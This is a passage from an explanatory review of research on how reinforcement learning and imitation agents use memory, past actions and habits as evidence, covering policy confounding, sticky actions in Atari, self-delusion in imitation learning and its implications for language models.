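**Collisions.** A linear probe of an agent's memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96% accuracy. Those ten numbers formed four clusters when plotted, one for collisions, one for free forward moves and two for turns. In this example, the action provides context for interpreting the agent's position. An unchanged position means there is a wall ahead if the agent tried to move forward, but gives no information about walls if it only turned.

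Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory was useful beyond the current trip by copying it into a second agent. After the first agent had walked from the start to the target, the second set off from the same start with the first agent's final memory instead of a blank one. The second agent had been trained to use such memories but had never been in the house. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, slightly above that of the best agents with cameras.

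Comparing this with the first agent's 62.9% overstates the effect, because the second agent did not attempt the trips on which the first had failed. Wijmans and colleagues made a better comparison by also starting second agents from a blank memory or from the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same route. Starting from the first agent's memory improved efficiency by 13 points over both. The untrained network had received the same inputs, so passing the history through a recurrent network was not enough here, and the agent had to learn what to keep.

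The transplanted memory was just as useful for walking back from the target to the start. The second agent did not just retrace the first agent's steps. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's distance from the nearest point on the first agent's path averaged 0.32 metres on the way to the target and 0.55 metres on the way back. It sometimes cut across a room where the first agent had gone around the sides.

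**Decoding a map.** Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, showing which areas near its route were open or blocked. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the drawn and true regions by the total area the two regions covered. The average overlap was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. The plans often included walls that the agent had never touched. For example, if the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor. Some of this knowledge must come from the decoder, which had learned from many houses what floor plans usually look like.

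The same method gave mixed results for agents with depth cameras. The memories of trained agents scored higher than those of untrained agents on one measure of accuracy but lower on another. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that map-building emerges only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the wall in front of it has less need to remember where it is.

The agents often took detours, going down a dead end and coming back. Wijmans and colleagues marked these detours by hand in 216 trips and found at least one in 62% of the trips, with an average length of about 100 steps. They then trained decoders to recover the agent's past positions from its memory. The decoders were noticeably less accurate for positions on a detour than for the rest of the route, which indicates that the memory kept less information about detours. This partly explains why the second agent took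 shortcuts, since the detours had largely disappeared from the memory it received.

The agent's ability to map a house may depend mostly on its position sensor, not on the record of its own actions. Every move in the simulator has an exact result. A turn changes the heading by 10 degrees, a free forward move changes the position by 25 cm, and a blocked one changes it by less. Two successive sensor readings are therefore enough to determine what the agent did and whether it hit something. The action input adds very little that the network couldn't compute from those readings, and Wijmans and colleagues do not report training an agent without the action input.

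In one of their experiments, the agents did use their actions alone. They gave new second agents a transplanted memory and, at each step, the previous action, but set all position and heading readings to zero. These agents often completed trips of up to five metres. Walking back to the start was easier, because the agent could make progress by turning around and going forward. This is true dead reckoning, although it relied on a memory the first agent had built with a working sensor. It also relied on every unobstructed move having exactly the intended result, which real robots' moves rarely do.

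### Judging the ground by how the body responds

When a command doesn't have exactly the intended result, an agent can learn about the world from the difference. If a robot pushes off with its usual force and its foot slides, the ground is probably slippery. Researchers still use this idea. Liu and colleagues cite FlowMo-WM, another world model from 2026, as one that infers motion and slowly changing disturbances from past images and actions together. Two older robot systems show how the idea works on physical machines.

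Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, taught a 12 kg four-legged robot without a camera to walk over varied ground. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and its training takes place entirely in simulation, in two stages:

1. A walking policy learns with access to 17 true facts about its situation, including the friction of the ground, the load on its back, the strength of its motors and the height of the terrain. Another network compresses these into eight numbers, which the policy uses to adjust its gait.
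2. A separate network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's joint movements, tilt, foot contacts and commands.

The real robot can't measure the 17 facts, so it uses the estimate. It updates the estimate ten times a second and chooses an action a hundred times a second. During the second stage of training, the simulated robot walks using its own estimates, which are very poor at first. If it walked using the true values, it would rarely stumble, and the network would not learn what stumbling implies about the ground.

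In simulation, the full system succeeded in 73.5% of trials, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true values. Without the estimates, the same walking policy succeeded in 52.1%. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the policy had learned to depend on the missing numbers. A policy trained from the start to work without them succeeded in 62.4%, so estimating the conditions added about 11 points. The estimates used both the robot's movements and its commands, so these results do not show how much the commands contributed.

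Estimating the 17 physical facts themselves worked less well, with a success rate of 56.5%. Different conditions can affect the robot's movements in the same way, so the robot can't tell them apart from half a second of walking, but it doesn't need to if they call for the same response. Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers don't have to be physically correct as long as they lead to the right action.

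Kumar and colleagues recorded the estimate while the real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic covers on its feet. The robot succeeded in 90% of attempts. Two of the estimate's eight numbers changed when the robot's feet began to slip. The robot soon recovered its normal rhythm, but the numbers stayed at their new values, consistent with the floor still being slippery.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a similar ability in a system with no separate estimator. A recurrent policy learned to turn and flip the cube in simulations with widely varying physical properties. OpenAI hoped the policy would use its memory to infer the properties of the particular cube and hand. On the real hand, the best version completed a difficult 26-turn sequence in two of ten attempts.

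To test this, the OpenAI team timed a long series of flips in simulation. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at roughly four seconds each. When the researchers erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip took much longer, and the times came back down afterward. This delay was smaller than the one at the start of the series because the cube was already in a good position in the hand. The physical conditions had not changed, so the memory must have held useful information about them. The researchers also noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a difficult turn. They suggested that after several seconds in which the cube barely moved, the policy's memory had lost the information it needed for flips.

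The inputs to this policy include the positions of the fingertips and the cube but not the policy's past actions. The network computes each action from its hidden vector, which it carries to the next step, so the vector can hold information about what the hand was about to do. If the action was drawn at random from several possible ones, the vector would not show which was drawn, but the movement of the fingers would partly show it. A recurrent network can therefore have some record of its past actions even when they are left out of its inputs.

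## Habits that stand in for memory

An agent's surroundings can also be evidence of what it saw earlier. If the lamp agent had turned into a left or right corridor depending on the lamp's colour, instead of pressing a button, its location would later be evidence of that colour, even if it remembered neither the lamp nor the turn. If someone had then pushed it into the other corridor, it would infer the wrong colour.

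Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that reinforcement learning agents can develop this shortcut without anyone intending it. They attribute it to policy confounding, a correlation between variables that exists only because the agent follows a particular policy.

### The Frozen T-Maze

In the main example, the agent starts at the left of a small maze and sees a green or purple signal. It must then travel right to the goal of the same colour. The correct goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong goal −1, and each step −0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network receives the last ten observations, and the shortest trip takes about eight steps, so the signal is still in the network's input when the agent reaches a goal.

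Once the agent has settled on going up after green and down after purple, the upper path always means green and the lower path always means purple. From the second step on, the agent no longer needs the signal and can choose its moves by location alone. This works only because the two paths do not overlap. The maze has other shortest routes that do, and an agent that used those would still need the signal.

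Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and tested them in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle, which slides an agent from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. The agents did well in the original maze but could no longer choose the correct goal in the icy copy. Like the overrides in the lamp example, the ice weakens the link between what the agent saw and the evidence it relies on.

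To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same ten observations twice, changing only the signal's colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour had a strong influence in the top right cell, close to a goal. That influence was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000. Over the same period, the colour's influence at the start grew. The agents had learned to use the signal late in the trip and then stopped using it there, although it remained in their input.

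### Sufficient in general, or only under one policy

To define the problem exactly, Suau and colleagues describe what a network uses as a state representation, Φ(s). This is a selection of the variables in the full state s, where s includes the history if the current observation is not enough. A representation is Markov if, for every state s and action a, it predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full state does:

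R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

A representation is minimal if removing any variable would break one of these conditions. In the Frozen T-Maze, the minimal representation contains only the signal and the current location.

A representation is π-Markov if the same conditions hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there, even if they fail everywhere else. Under the best policy with two separate paths, location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

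The do-operator, which marks a value as set from outside, distinguishes the two cases. A policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the corresponding predictions of the next state differ. The left side averages over the states in which the policy itself produces this value of Φ. The right side considers every state with that value, including states the policy never reaches. For example, an agent that follows the best policy and finds itself at the green goal will get +1, because it would be there only if the signal had been green. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

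In their first theorem, Suau and colleagues prove that if a policy lets the agent drop a variable from a minimal representation and still predict correctly along its own path, then that policy confounds the smaller representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the smaller representation would predict correctly in every state, visited or not, so it would be Markov in the full sense. This is impossible because removing any variable from a minimal representation leaves one that is not fully Markov.

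A policy can also make a useless variable look informative. Suau and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent sees both its location and a clock. If the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the time alone determines where it is, and a network could choose every move by the clock. They based this example on work by Song and colleagues, who found game-playing agents responding to on-screen timers and background clouds that happened to correlate with their progress.

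Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with unfamiliar routes out-of-trajectory generalization. The environment's rules and rewards stay the same, and the agent could have taken the new route during training. In one of their examples, an office robot fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy, because it had previously been in that room only when someone wanted copies.

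Many other shortcuts come from the training data. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers added an irrelevant pair of answer tags to factual questions that a language model agent usually answered by searching the web. When they later added the tags to a mathematics problem that required running code, the agent searched the web instead. A designer could prevent this by removing the tags from the data. The Frozen T-Maze has no such flaw, because signal and location are unrelated until the agent starts acting consistently.

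### When agents form the habit

Suau and colleagues compared two standard algorithms. PPO learns only from steps that its current policy has just taken. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that also includes steps taken by earlier versions of its policy. They trained ten agents with each algorithm in the Frozen T-Maze and in two other grid worlds:

- **Key2Door.** The agent collects a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other end. It can't see whether it has the key. In training it always starts beside the key, so being near the door implies having it. In the test it starts near the door without the key.
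- **Diversion.** The agent crosses a grid with two rows and sees both its column and its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row. In the test, a barrier forces it into the bottom row.

Diversion shows that policy confounding isn't limited to forgetting, since the agent ignores something that is part of its current observation.

In all three, PPO's return in the altered mazes rose at first, along with its return in the original ones, then fell once the agents had committed to a route. While an agent is still trying different routes, its experience includes cases in which location and signal disagree. Later, nearly all its data come from one route per signal, so a network that ignores the signal incurs no penalty. An agent that kept a separate table entry for every state would avoid this problem because it would not merge states that look alike along its usual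 route.

With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN still performed optimally in both the original and the altered mazes long after it had settled on a policy. When the buffer held only 10,000 steps, its return in the altered mazes fell. The small buffer had discarded the varied early experience and contained only steps from recent, nearly identical policies.

Random actions can restore some of the variety. DQN with the small buffer still coped with the ice if it kept choosing one action in ten at random, and PPO coped if the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The same approach worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door. Figures in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggest why. They come from a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door, because it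 starts next to the key. An agent that takes the best action 80% of the time has it on 99.7% of visits, so moderate noise produces very few visits without the key. Much more noise could change which route is best, as it would for an agent walking along a cliff edge.

### Memorised games

If both the environment and the policy are completely predictable, an agent doesn't need to observe anything. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and neither did the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, which researchers use to train agents on Atari games. Every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick commands always had the same result, so an agent could get a high score by memorising a good sequence and playing it back. This is dead reckoning with no correction from observations, and it works as long as nothing unexpected happens.

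*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit deterministic games. It stores every history it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for something better. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each step, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new command and repeats the previous one. The table compares average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

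| Game | Brute, predictable | Brute, sticky | DQN, predictable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When the games were predictable, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and all of its score in each game, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. DQN's policy responded to the screen, so it could recover when a command did not go through.

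Machado and colleagues also considered starting each game from a random position. This does less to prevent memorisation, because the game is predictable from that point on and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some commands with random ones makes the whole game unpredictable, but in a game such as Q*bert one random move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can stop sending a dangerous command before the character reaches the edge, and the game will probably have stopped repeating it by then.

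Sticky actions also give the action record a legitimate use. The game sometimes repeats the last command it carried out instead of the agent's new one, so that last command is part of the state. An agent benefits from knowing its latest action but gains little from memorising a long list of actions.

*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores somewhat but did not change which of two standard algorithms did better.

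### How a common default setting can strengthen the habit

Suau's later paper explains why some forms of training are more prone to policy confounding than others. Many algorithms, including PPO, sample actions from the current policy and make each one more or less likely according to a score. One possible score is the Q-value, Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value V of all the situations that look the same to the network:

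A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Researchers normally use advantages because they make training less noisy. Suau proves that they also depend on how common a situation is:

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is the probability of this state-action pair among all the pairs the network treats as the same, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. If a pair is very common, the first factor is close to zero, so the agent learns little from seeing it again.

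In Key2Door, suppose the network looks only at location and the agent is beside the door. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the policy. The advantages change as the policy improves:

| Probability of taking the best action | Has the key when beside the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
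| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every success strengthens "move right beside the door", and a failure does nothing to weaken it. With advantages, successes soon have almost no effect, while each rare failure has a large one. In theory, the two scores give the same result on average, but each update uses a small batch that may contain no case in which the agent lacked the key. Training on such a batch with Q-values reinforces the habit, while training on it with advantages changes the policy very little.

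In all three grid worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. This seems to contradict the 2023 results, in which PPO failed despite using advantages. Suau suspected that those failures came from a common default setting that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so that even tiny ones count again. Agents failed the Key2Door test when trained with this rescaling but passed without it. PPO's reliance on recent experience may therefore explain less of the original failures than the first paper suggested. Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

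The Frozen T-Maze results leave some doubt about how advantages help. Agents trained on advantages responded to the signal throughout the maze, but they also kept using a variety of routes, whereas agents trained on Q-values settled on one route for each colour. The advantages may have preserved the use of the signal directly, or they may have kept the routes varied enough that location never became a reliable substitute for it. Suau doesn't claim that advantages guarantee a good representation, and draws no conclusions about more complex tasks, since all three grid worlds were designed to expose the problem.

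### Relying on the wrong part of the past

The agent in the Frozen T-Maze ignored something it needed. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in larger networks with memory. POPGym Arcade is a set of ten simple video games, each with one version that shows everything relevant on the screen and another that hides part of the state.

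Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each past frame affected the estimate of future reward that an agent made at the end of an episode. They calculated how much the estimate would change if a frame changed slightly, then divided by the total for all frames. When the screen shows everything, older frames add no useful information, so all the influence should come from the most recent part of the episode. Instead, it was spread across the whole episode in every game and for every type of memory they tested, which they call "value smearing". The same thing happened when they trained a network to predict only the next reward, and in agents trained with PPO and DQN.

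Policy confounding could plausibly contribute. An agent that acts consistently passes through similar sequences of frames, so an old frame can help predict the present one, much as the clock did in Suau and colleagues' example. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A network might also fail to learn which inputs to discard.

An unusual event can affect an agent long after it stops being relevant. Wang and colleagues recorded an episode of CartPole, a game in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and added random noise to only one frame. The noise could still change which action the agent preferred 50 or 100 steps later. The type of memory in this test had achieved average scores of at least 0.95 out of 1 on every version of CartPole, so the weakness did not show in its ordinary scores. A network that receives only a fixed window of recent frames would recover once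 the noisy frame left the window, but a recurrent network has no fixed point by which it must recover.

Random noise is an artificial disturbance, and Wang and colleagues described this test as a proof of concept in an early version of the paper. The test also measures changes in the agent's choices, not how many games it would lose as a result.

### When the habit is worth having

Suau and colleagues acknowledge that these habits can be useful when memory, computing power or data are limited. Remembering even a simple signal can be hard to learn. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trained recurrent networks to copy an expert in a T-shaped maze whose corridor cells all look identical, so the networks could not use their location to recover the signal. With four possible signals, six of eight networks learned to remember the signal through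 a corridor of 5 cells, four through 10 cells, one through 20, and none through 40 or 80. With two possible signals, the networks were reliable up to 20 cells, but only three to six of the eight succeeded at 40 and 80. An agent that could walk along a different side of the corridor for each signal would not need to remember the signal, because it could infer it from its position.

How much the agent loses by relying on the habit depends on how often something moves it off its path. Suppose ice switches the agent to the other path on a fraction p of its trips. An agent that remembers the signal always gets +1 at the goal, while one that relies on location gets +1 or −1, for an average of 1 − 2p. If the ice affects one trip in a hundred, remembering the signal gains only 0.02 per trip, less than the penalty for a single step. A habit that fails this rarely may be reasonable if a wrong goal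 is the worst that can happen, but not if the mistake is a robot driving into someone.

But reinforcement learning doesn't make this comparison. Suau and colleagues' agents never encountered ice in training, so training gave no information about p or how bad a mistake would be. The habit also saved them little, because the signal was still in their input. DQN agents with a large buffer kept using the signal and did equally well on the usual path, so the robust behaviour would not have reduced reward in that maze.

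Other tasks do involve a trade-off. Machado and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison of Atari agents, in which those trained with random disturbances did worse than memorising agents when the games were predictable and better when they were not.

An agent with poor memory can also go back and check the evidence. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates agents in a maze where the correct goal matches an object in a side room. An agent with perfect memory looked at the object once and went straight to the goal. An agent with a 40% chance of losing its memory learned to observe the object for longer. An agent with a 70% chance of losing its memory learned to return to the object when it seemed to have forgotten what it saw. Checking takes extra steps and works only if the evidence is still there, but unlike the location habit, it doesn't depend on how the agent got to where it is.

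Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* that agents also have to overwrite information when circumstances change. If the correct goal in the Frozen T-Maze switched halfway through a trip and a new signal announced it, an agent that held on to the first signal would go to the wrong goal even without ice.

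## When an agent takes its own choice as evidence

An agent in the Frozen T-Maze that finds itself on the upper path can infer that the signal was green, because it saw the signal before it chose the path. If it had never seen the signal and had gone up at random, the same inference would be wrong half the time. This error is called self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues show that models trained to imitate experts are prone to it, and that a larger model or more recordings of the experts would not remove it.

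### How imitation produces the error

The error arises in four steps:

1. Experts know a hidden fact and act on it.
2. A model learns to predict the experts' actions and observations from recordings that leave out the fact.
3. Someone uses the model as an agent. The model predicts what an expert would do next, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out.
4. The action joins the history, and the model conditions on it when making its next prediction, just as it did in training.

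In the recordings, an action is evidence of the hidden fact because an expert who knew the fact chose it. The model's own action looks the same in the history, but the model chose it without knowing the fact.

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely. The experts know where the prize is and always open the right box, so the recordings contain no frogs. The model doesn't know where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half, samples box 1, and updates its belief before seeing what is inside. If it conditions on its choice, the result is

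P(prize in 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the belief stays where it was:

P(prize in 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

The conditioning model assigns probability 1 to winning the prize, whichever box it samples. This certainty doesn't reduce its winnings, since any choice wins half the time without more information. It would matter if the model could pay a small fee to look inside the box before opening it, because a model already certain of winning has no reason to pay.

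### A loop with no evidence in it

The error can grow when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and an expert picks the correct one 90% of the time. The agent gets no observations and chooses its first action, A, by coin flip. Conditioning on that action raises its belief that A is correct to 0.9, so the probability that it samples A again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does, its belief rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988.

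| Times the agent has chosen A in a row | Belief in A, conditioning | Chance of A next | Belief in A, intervening | Chance of A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 82% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.988 | 89% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 90% | 0.5 | 50% |

The chance of repeating levels off at 90% because an expert who knows that A is correct chooses it 90% of the time. Any sequence of actions is exactly as likely to come from this agent as from an expert. But the agent settles on the wrong action half the time, while an expert's usual action is the correct one. A test of how well the model predicts experts would therefore not reveal the problem.

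Feedback does not always break the loop. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five levers, or arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. That result is three times as likely if another arm is the best, so it should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third. But an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best, so an agent that treats its own pull as evidence also multiplies the odds by six. Together, these updates double the odds after a failure and multiply them by eighteen after a payout, so the agent becomes more confident in the arm it pulled whatever the result.

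In one simulated run, arm 1 was the best, but the conditioning agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and received only five rewards. It settled on the best arm in one of three runs. The agent that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of problem for 2,000 steps while varying the reliability of the expert and the feedback. The intervening agent matched the expert's performance whenever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning agent matched it in some settings, but in others it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it. A slight change in the reliability of either the expert or the feedback could change which of these happened.

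The change is abrupt because an agent that is convinced of the wrong arm receives false evidence from its own choices and true evidence from the feedback, and over thousands of steps the stronger evidence determines what it believes. With Ortega and colleagues' expert, the two are equally strong when the feedback is right six times out of seven, or about 86% of the time. Their feedback was right only 75% of the time, so the false evidence was stronger. A more reliable expert makes the problem worse, because the agent then gives more weight to choices it mistakes for the expert's. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that the conditioning agent succeeded in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes.

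### Acting on a guess without believing it

To avoid the loop, the agent should draw its next action from

P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

where a₁ to aₜ are its past actions and o₁ to oₜ its observations. In practice, it can draw one hypothesis about the hidden fact at random, in proportion to its current belief, and do what an expert would do if that hypothesis were true. It then updates its belief using only the result, and draws a new hypothesis for the next step. This procedure is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using the best one known. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the treatment of actions as interventions, and it converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

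*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) notes that copying what the expert would do under each hypothesis isn't necessarily the fastest way to learn the hidden fact. In Baisero's example of the two exits, an expert who knows which exit is good walks straight to it without visiting the priest, so an agent that copies the expert in this way never visits the priest either. The agent avoids false confidence, but it has no example of how to resolve its uncertainty.

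### Why the same inference can be sound or deluded

The agent in the maze and the agent with the boxes use the same formula. As with the lamp, the formula is sound only if P(a | s) describes how the agent actually chose. In the maze, P(a | s) does describe this, because the agent could see the signal when it chose its path. With the boxes, the agent takes P(a | s) from experts' behaviour, although it chose box 1 with probability one half wherever the prize was.

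Many real choices fall between these cases. Suppose the maze agent glimpses the signal through fog and therefore takes the correct path 60% of the time, while experts take it 90% of the time. If the agent later remembers going up but not the glimpse, it should assign green a probability of 0.6. Using the experts' reliability would give 0.9, and treating the move as an intervention would give 0.5, which ignores the information from the glimpse.

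If the agent still remembers the glimpse, its move adds no new evidence. Counting both would multiply the odds of 1.5 by 1.5 and raise the belief to 0.69. Similarly, ten moves that all follow from one glimpse provide no more evidence than the glimpse itself, but a model that treats them as an expert's independent choices would count that evidence ten times.

A conversation with a language model is another mixed case. The user's words are evidence about information the model lacks, such as what the user wants, but the model's own guesses are not. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its intervened version, which is the same symbol produced by the agent itself, as entirely different symbols. With two possible symbols, there are 8 histories of length three, but 64 if the agent also tracks who produced each symbol.

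The harm from conditioning on past actions depends on whether most of the agent's evidence comes from those actions or from its observations. Vuorio and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on recordings of people who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when they expect ice. The car has no forecast, and it could conclude from its own high speed that the road isn't icy. This false evidence would make little difference if the car's handling constantly revealed how slippery the road was. The danger is greatest when the hidden fact always affects the expert's behaviour but only occasionally affects what the agent can observe. For example, ice may have no visible effect on a straight road until the car has to brake.

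### Teaching with an expert who knows the fact

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that makes a model treat its own actions correctly without any explicit causal calculation. The model learns from two signals:

- **Factual.** The model predicts the next observation, and the environment then produces it. The penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
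- **Counterfactual.** The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own, which goes into the history. An expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what it would have done in the same situation. The penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, and the expert's action is then discarded.

This works because the model chose every past action in its training histories without access to the hidden fact. Those actions provide no evidence about the fact beyond what the observations already contain, so a model that treated them as evidence would predict the expert less accurately. Ortega and colleagues prove that a model gets the lowest penalty when it treats past actions as interventions.

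The method resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert labels the situations that a learner reaches. DAgger was meant to give the learner practice in situations that experts don't normally reach. If nothing is hidden from the learner, this practice matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But if the expert knows something the learner doesn't, the learner needs the expert's corrections even when it predicts the recorded behaviour perfectly.

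Recordings alone are not enough for this method. If the model samples an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the sampled action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

Vuorio and colleagues offer a partial solution. They let the imitator explore the environment, and they train a network to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. The network then labels the experts' recordings with the fact it inferred, and a policy learns to imitate the experts given that label. In use, the agent infers the fact from the environment's responses and not from its own choices. This method beat ordinary imitation in their tests. They also prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only if the fact stays constant, the recordings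 are infinitely long and infinitely many, and each one visits every situation and action repeatedly.

On-policy self-distillation, a method closely related to counterfactual teaching, is now popular for language models. Robert and Qader (2026) review it in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. A student model writes an answer, and the teacher, a copy of the model that has also received the reference solution, scores every word. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. As in Ortega and colleagues' method, the history contains the student's own choices, and the teacher has information the student lacks. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls this arrangement "information-asymmetric", as opposed to training in which teacher and student receive the same input.

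The main difficulty is similar to the one in the priest example. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to hesitate, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to stop using them, although it still has to work out the answer. In one of the studies that Robert and Qader review, this kind of training lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. They draw a rule from robotics that privileged information is safe if the student can infer it from what it will observe when deployed. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot met this condition because it could estimate the relevant properties of the ground from its own recent movements.

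### Retraining a model on its own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that a model can lose its delusions without an expert's help. Let o be the hidden observation that the expert acts on, π the expert's policy, and τ the probability of each outcome s′. A model trained on the expert's recordings learns

Q(s′ | a) = Σₒ τ(s′ | a, o) · P(o) · π(a | o) / P(a)

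The last factor, π(a | o) / P(a), is the trace of what the expert knew. With the boxes, it is 2 when the prize is in the chosen box and 0 when it isn't, which turns a probability of one half into certainty. When the model acts for itself, its choice doesn't depend on o, so the factor is 1. A model retrained on its own actions and their real outcomes therefore learns

Q(s′ | a) = Σₒ τ(s′ | a, o) · P(o)

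This is the correct prediction for an intervention. The proof holds only if the hidden fact is drawn independently of the model's action and the environment returns the true result.

That requirement also explains an apparent conflict with Ortega and colleagues, who warn that a language model trained on its own text will only confirm its delusions. In their example, generated text ends up in a collection of web pages without the outcomes of any wrong guesses, whereas Douglas and colleagues' model learns from guesses paired with their outcomes.

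To test the idea, Douglas and colleagues invented a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the last five change from game to game. They trained a small transformer on recorded games by experts, who know the whole code and never need to try again. The transformer therefore learns that the lock opens once an expert has set the final switches, and when it plays by itself, it predicts success after guessing their settings. Douglas and colleagues then retrained it on its own games, marking those in which the lock stayed shut as failures.

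| Model | Delusion measure (0 is best) | Found the code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not given | 0.05% |

Delusion is measured here as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions of success and the correct ones. Retraining reduced it to about an eighth of its earlier value, but the model opened the lock hardly any more often. It had mainly learned how likely its guesses were to be wrong. The expert games were still useful, since a model trained only on random play almost never found the code. The experiment used one small network on an invented game, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to later work.

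They also describe a related error in which the hidden fact is the agent's own skill. In a card game, playing three diamonds in a row always wins, while starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. A model trained on random players learns that most winners started with a heart, because few players who started with a diamond went on to play two more. If the model imitates winners, it starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would play two more diamonds if it started with one. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games removes this error too, in the limit.

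### What this implies for language models

A language model first learns to predict text written by people, who often knew things they didn't state. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. The name is then in the model's context, where it looks like text from someone who had checked, so the model may treat it as true.

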